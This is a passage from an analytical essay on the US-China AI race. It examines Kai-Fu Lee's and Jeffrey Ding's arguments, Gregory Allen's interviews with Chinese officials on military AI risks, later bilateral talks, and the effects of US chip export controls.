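China has gained most in autonomous AI. By 2023, Chinese and American companies were both carrying passengers in driverless taxis. In robotics, Lee said in 2025 that the Chinese firm Unitree was the furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots because of cheaper parts and faster production, though the best research ideas might still come from the United States. Unitree's robots were a highlight of China's televised Spring Festival gala in 2026 (Asia Society, 2026). A stage performance shows little about whether robots can do useful work, and Lee's fund holds stakes in robotics companies, but the price advantage is real evidence of the kind of strength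 he had described.

### Ding's test of the data argument

Six months before Lee's book appeared, Ding tried to measure how much China's data was worth. His AI Potential Index scored each country on four drivers of AI progress, based on its percentage of the world total.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
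| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI firms; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

With equal weights, China had about half the American score. Ding then asked how important data would have to be for the two countries to draw level. Suppose data has *w* times the weight of each other driver. China's three other scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the totals are equal when

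48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*

which gives *w* = 76.1 ÷ 14.5, or about 5.25. Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but loose. He had multiplied data by 2.29 and divided everything else by 2.29, and the ratio between the two is 2.29 squared. At parity, data would make up nearly two thirds of the whole index.

This result is weaker evidence against Lee than it looks, because Ding's measure of data covers only breadth. If each Chinese user generated three times as much data as a user anywhere else, China would have about 43 per cent of the world's data and the United States about 4 per cent. Data would then need only about twice the weight of each other driver for China to come out ahead. Leaving out hardware, as Lee and Sheehan did, would on its own lower the required weight to about 2.5 times. With both changes, China comes out slightly ahead even at equal weights. Lee's conclusion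 is therefore compatible with Ding's numbers only if one accepts the claim about depth and also assumes that chips do not matter.

### How fast China spreads technology

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding later questioned the other half of Lee's case, China's talent for implementation. He argued that most Western observers should have watched how widely a country's businesses use existing inventions instead of watching for the next one. His model was the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States rose because almost every branch of its industry adopted machine tools, not because it dominated the newest inventions.

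Ding found China weak by that standard. Most businesses would get AI through cloud computing, which is rented computing power. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American firms used it, and the Chinese rate was less than half that. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun to use data-based predictions. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. Censorship and rules on keeping data inside the country made cloud services harder to use. Ding accepted that China had done very well with mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought these were exceptions.

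Lee and Ding disagree less than it seems. Lee's examples were internet companies that compete for consumers, while Ding's were ordinary firms. When Lee scored business AI, he too gave the United States 90 points out of 100, and he and Sheehan had noted that Chinese companies' data was of poorer quality. The mistake was to treat the success of a few apps as a sign of how the whole economy would behave.

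Ding's evidence is now dated, however. In May 2026 he repeated his argument in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, and again relied on a Chinese cloud adoption rate half that of the United States. The Chinese minister's figure for 2025, that over 30 per cent of manufacturers above a modest size use AI, suggests much faster change since 2020. But that figure comes from a government with adoption targets to meet, and it does not measure how much those manufacturers use AI. *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* (Chow, 2026) reports a University of Hong Kong academic's opposing view that China's strength in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead.

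A reader of the newsletter also objected that Ding did not take seriously how quickly AI might improve. Ding had acknowledged that AI could spread faster than electricity did if it speeds up its own development. But he pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. He expected such changes to take many years across a whole economy. The evidence so far supports Ding on office software and cloud services, but is much less clear for factories.

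### Were large language models the new breakthrough?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a deep-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write and program. Lee and Sheehan had written that the American advantage might be restored by a breakthrough, which they defined as a new approach that "dramatically increases the power of algorithms to understand and learn".

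For the question of which country leads, ChatGPT was close enough to the breakthrough Lee and Sheehan had described. Language models do not qualify in a narrow technical sense, because they are a form of deep learning and Google researchers had published the design behind them in 2017, before Lee's book came out. But they removed the limit on which Lee had based his case. In 2018 he wrote that AI worked only in "clearly defined single domains" and that engineers knew of no path to more general abilities. One language model can translate, write software and discuss a medical diagnosis. The centre of the field also moved back to a few elite laboratories, most of them American, as Lee and Sheehan had said it would after a breakthrough.

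It also weakened the argument from data. Developers often train language models on text from the open internet, as Ding noted, so records of people's bus tickets and vegetable purchases gave Chinese companies little help. Lee nevertheless told Evdaimon (2023) in April 2023 that he "certainly" stood by the idea that data was the new oil, though he said that Chinese internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted with it. Evdaimon, a former colleague whose employer had invested in two of Lee's funds, did not press him on the point. Chips, which Lee and Sheehan had left out, became one of the main constraints on Chinese developers.

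Lee himself founded 01.AI in 2023 to build language models, and in March 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that it had narrowed its lag behind American companies like OpenAI to less than twelve months. In January 2025 he announced that 01.AI would stop training the very largest models from scratch and concentrate on smaller, faster ones that could make money, as TechNode (2025) reported. He expected three Chinese developers of large models to survive: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

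DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a reasoning model that same month, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The company said it had used less advanced chips than its Western rivals and spent less. In March 2025 Lee said he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind the United States "in everything", but that it was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025).

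DeepSeek fits Lee's picture of China in one respect, because it made an existing kind of product cheaper. But matching the frontier so closely also took excellent researchers, whom he had expected to matter less. The second part of his concession with Sheehan explains more, because American companies could not keep the essential methods to themselves, so their advantage shrank from years to months.

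### The gap in late 2026

Press reports from September and October 2026 still put the United States ahead, but describe the gap as closing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record, and said that a wider group of Chinese developers was now matching DeepSeek's advances. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a Johns Hopkins University researcher who called the gap "narrow and fragile". A 3 per cent difference in test scores may well amount to several months of work. If models are improving faster than they were in 2024, a lag of a few months is also a larger gap in capability than it was then.

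In March 2025, Lee estimated that China was three months behind the United States in some core technologies. His latest estimate is less favorable to China. In November 2026 he put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, six to twelve months behind those of the largest American companies, according to *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also said that the United States was "way ahead" in breakthroughs and that Chinese companies cared more about profit than about winning a race. He had divided the two countries' strengths in the same way in 2018, but he thought then that the age of breakthroughs had ended for the time being.

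## What Chinese officials told Gregory Allen about the risks of AI

Gregory Allen, then an adjunct fellow at CNAS, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to learn what Chinese officials and soldiers thought about AI. In July he attended the World Peace Forum, a large foreign-policy conference in Beijing, and in October the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in the same city. He then went to an investor conference in Hong Kong and made a fact-finding visit to Shenzhen. He met dozens of people, including senior diplomats, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank scholars and company executives.

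Allen's report, published with CNAS in February 2019, supported much of the "AI superpower" consensus. He concluded that Xi and other leaders regarded AI as critical to future military and economic power and believed that China had already reached the first rank, a goal the 2017 plan had set for 2020. A Tsinghua University study described a race of "two giants", and Allen agreed, with some caveats, that China belonged in the first rank. But Chinese officials said they feared an AI arms race, and they were worried about their country's dependence on foreign chips, two findings that fitted the consensus badly.

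### Public and private warnings

The most prominent public warning came from Fu Ying, a former ambassador to Britain and vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. In a speech at the World Peace Forum, she said Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind, and that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat. In a white paper two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, urged the government to avoid arms races in AI. Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, said at Davos in January 2019 that he was concerned global competition over AI could lead to war.

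Officials shared more specific fears with Allen in private. One thought AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a government may be more willing to attack if it risks machines instead of soldiers. Others pointed out that countries had no clear norms for using such systems, so one side could misread the other and unintentionally escalate a conflict. One official gave the example of a drone incident, as Vincent (2019) reported in *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*.

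At a closed discussion during the World Peace Forum, a senior scholar from a think tank of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He also acknowledged that they might fail because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

### Reasons for doubt

Allen also presented considerable evidence that conflicted with these statements. At the Xiangshan Forum, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, said China aimed to close the gap with the most advanced powers by using a military revolution based on information and "intelligent technology". The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms manufacturer NORINCO, forecast that lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, would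 be common by 2025. "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," he said. He also thought AI might come to dominate military command.

A think-tank scholar told Allen that China expected to gain from such a change because the United States would probably spend too much maintaining its existing weapons and too little on new ones that could make them obsolete. China had less to protect and could go straight to cheap autonomous systems, such as unmanned submarines that threaten American aircraft carriers.

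China was already exporting military drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One manufacturer, Ziyan, had sold the Emirates the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone that it offered to fit with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan said on its website that the drone could carry out precision strikes autonomously.

For Allen, the strongest sign of insincerity was China's position at the United Nations. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) lists the five conditions: the weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Kania noted that no armed force seems to want a weapon it can't switch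 off, and that an indiscriminate one would already break the laws of war.

Zeng's forecast for 2025 is hard to check because, as Kania pointed out, people can't readily tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally put a true "AI weapon" into service. But the PLA's general direction has not changed. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration*, published in May 2026, describes an aggressive shift in the PLA towards AI and automation.

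Allen did not conclude that the officials were lying. Governments have often lamented an arms race while taking part in it. A country can fear autonomous weapons and still develop them, because it may be even more afraid of facing a rival that has them when it does not.

### How much the officials' words were worth

Many of the people Allen met were used to speaking to foreigners. His invitations to the two Beijing forums came from Tsinghua University, a foreign-affairs institute, a strategic studies institute and the PLA's own Academy of Military Science. In a footnote, he described Fu Ying as an important advocate for China among American think tanks. Private remarks were not necessarily more candid, since a diplomat could expect a visiting analyst to repeat them in Washington.

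Allen later learned that such remarks committed the PLA to little. He joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as director of strategy and policy, then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so Chinese diplomats cannot easily speak for it.

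By then Allen was more suspicious. He argued that China was improving its reputation by calling for dialogue while accepting none of the drawbacks of taking part. But the refusal does not prove that the PLA was unconcerned, because an army that believes it is behind has other reasons to avoid discussing its weaknesses.

Chinese-language journal articles offer an independent check on what officials told Allen, because they were not written for foreign visitors. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, published by CSET, the Georgetown think tank that also published Acharya and Arnold's spending estimate, examines 58 such articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers expected AI to make armed forces better at finding and striking targets, but also to weaken deterrence between China and the United States. Most often they argued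 that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and make it harder for a country to retaliate after an attack. Their concerns are close to those the officials had described to Allen.

The articles also show how fear and rearmament could go together. Chinese military experts thought China was behind in AI during the years when many Americans feared it was winning the race. The experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. CSET compared this with Cold War fears of a "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. The experts worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences or leave the country too little time to respond, and they often cited the American lead as a reason for China to speed up its own work. The PLA was short of data, technically trained personnel and advanced processors.

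CSET's study is good evidence that specialists were worried, but not of what senior commanders thought. Authors who want more money for military research also have a motive to exaggerate the threat. Still, there seems to have been little evidence for the opposite belief. Sam Bresnick, a researcher, told Lawfare that people he met in government and industry thought China cared less about AI's risks than the United States did, but that their reasons never quite satisfied him. A second CSET study, of 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, described the obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw to developing and using military AI.

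### From refusal to talks

Chinese and American leaders have since discussed some of the same worries. In 2024, after a year of negotiations, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as CNAS noted in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but does not mention AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new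 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments' new dialogue on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. On 20 November, after returning from the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. The wording is also looser than the 2024 wording, since a person can be involved in a decision without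 making it. An understanding this vague is weak evidence of how the PLA will behave, but the planned memorandum would at least be progress after the PLA's earlier refusals to talk.

### War abroad and control at home

The worries Allen recorded were about war between states. They give little evidence of whether China's leaders also feared AI as a threat to Party rule, a possibility suggested by the 2017 plan's lines on social stability. Allen heard mostly enthusiasm about using AI within China. At the Xiangshan Forum, General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police boasted about facial recognition and other AI in Xinjiang, where China's Uighur minority has suffered severe persecution. A think-tank scholar looked forward to a world where nobody could commit a crime without being caught. Both remarks fit Graham Allison's picture of AI as a tool of control.

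Chatbots created a different political problem, because they can write things that no censor has approved. In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. These require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are much better evidence than Allen's interviews that the authorities saw AI as a political risk. But the government wanted to control what chatbots told people without holding back the technology, so the rules exempt research and products that developers do not offer to the public in China.

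In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He called for systems to detect dangers early and respond to emergencies, so that AI would remain safe, reliable and controllable. This is stronger evidence of concern among China's top leaders than Fu Ying's speech because Xi was addressing his own officials, although state media published the remarks. By "controllable" he could have meant preventing technical accidents, political trouble or both.

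China's proposals to other countries that summer are harder to interpret, because a government may sincerely want common safety rules and also want to write them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan combined calls for safety standards and risk assessment with offers to help developing countries build their own AI.

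### Allen's forecasts about chips

In 2019 Allen made forecasts about semiconductors, a subject Lee had set aside. He expected chips to become the focus of non-military AI competition between countries, because the most advanced systems needed ever more computing power and increasingly ran on custom chips. He thought China's prospects in AI chips were strong, probably stronger than in semiconductors as a whole. He expected China to at least narrow the gap with foreign firms in many parts of the chip market within five years.

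Chips did become the centre of the competition. In April 2018, the United States had already brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to bankruptcy by banning sales of American components to the company. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its most advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to all of China.

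In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, Allen explained why the 2022 rules had little effect at first. They covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could blow fuses on its finished A100 chips to slow data exchange without reducing processing power. It legally sold the modified chips as the A800. The H800, a similar version of its next chip, also stayed legal until October 2023, and DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on H800s. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all were of AI chips.

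Allen was optimistic about Chinese AI chips because specialised designs might make up for older factories. Chipmakers label manufacturing processes by a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. Google had made its first specialised AI chip with a 28-nanometre process, already widely available in China, and claimed that the chip was 15 to 30 times faster at AI tasks than ordinary graphics chips of the time. In mid-2019, Huawei seemed to confirm that China could compete when it released the Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre AI chip, before Nvidia's first chip of that generation. But the Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured it, so the Ascend 910 was evidence that China could design a competitive chip, but not that it could make one at home.

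The forecast of a narrowing gap was right for about two years for the most advanced chips. In 2019 SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, was introducing a 14-nanometre process that Intel and Samsung had reached in 2014, so it was about five years behind. It began 7-nanometre production in July 2021, only three years after the first phone chips of that generation. But in December 2025 Allen told a Senate subcommittee that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years, which put it more than seven years behind (*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). SMIC lacked extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. It had reportedly ordered one in April 2018, but export controls blocked it.

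The forecast was more accurate for other parts of the industry. Allen cited a 2024 analysis by the investment research firm Bernstein Research, which expected China to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing, but perhaps not for equipment and materials. Much of the growth came from older types of chips.

Making enough AI chips was also difficult. A source told Allen that only about 16 of the 80 Huawei chips on each SMIC wafer were fully functional. Huawei got far more by using shell companies to order over two million from TSMC, according to government officials. Two chips make one Ascend 910C processor, and about three quarters of the processors worked after assembly. Each reportedly delivers about 60 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running a finished model. The stock would have equalled about 450,000 H100s for that purpose, more than twice the number in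 the largest AI cluster then operating. But DeepSeek reportedly found the chips unattractive for training. A new American rule in January 2025 was also meant to stop Huawei from using TSMC again.

Allen's view of American policy changed more than his view of chips. In 2019 he wrote that American leaders had stronger tools for improving their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's, and should set their priorities accordingly. In 2025 he told the senators that denying China advanced chips and the means to make them was the most strategically significant American move in the AI race so far. He thought that without it China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He accepted that the controls had increased China's desire for self-reliance, but argued that desire alone was not enough to build advanced factories.

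His claim about the million-chip cluster can't be tested, and he advocates the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had no reason to make American policy look effective when he said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

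By late 2026 the shortage was still large. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, projected how far US compute would exceed what Chinese firms could use under two American policies. The looser policy would let Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The stricter one would restrict such rental, stop smuggling and withdraw licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100.

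| US policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The United States stays ahead in every case, but the size of its lead in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself. Allen's optimism about Chinese AI chips was therefore premature for 2024 but may prove partly right by 2030. Chinese developers' models have stayed within months of the best American models despite a large shortage of chips.

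*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. In an interview, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Allen explained why advanced American chips that reach China could threaten US military superiority.
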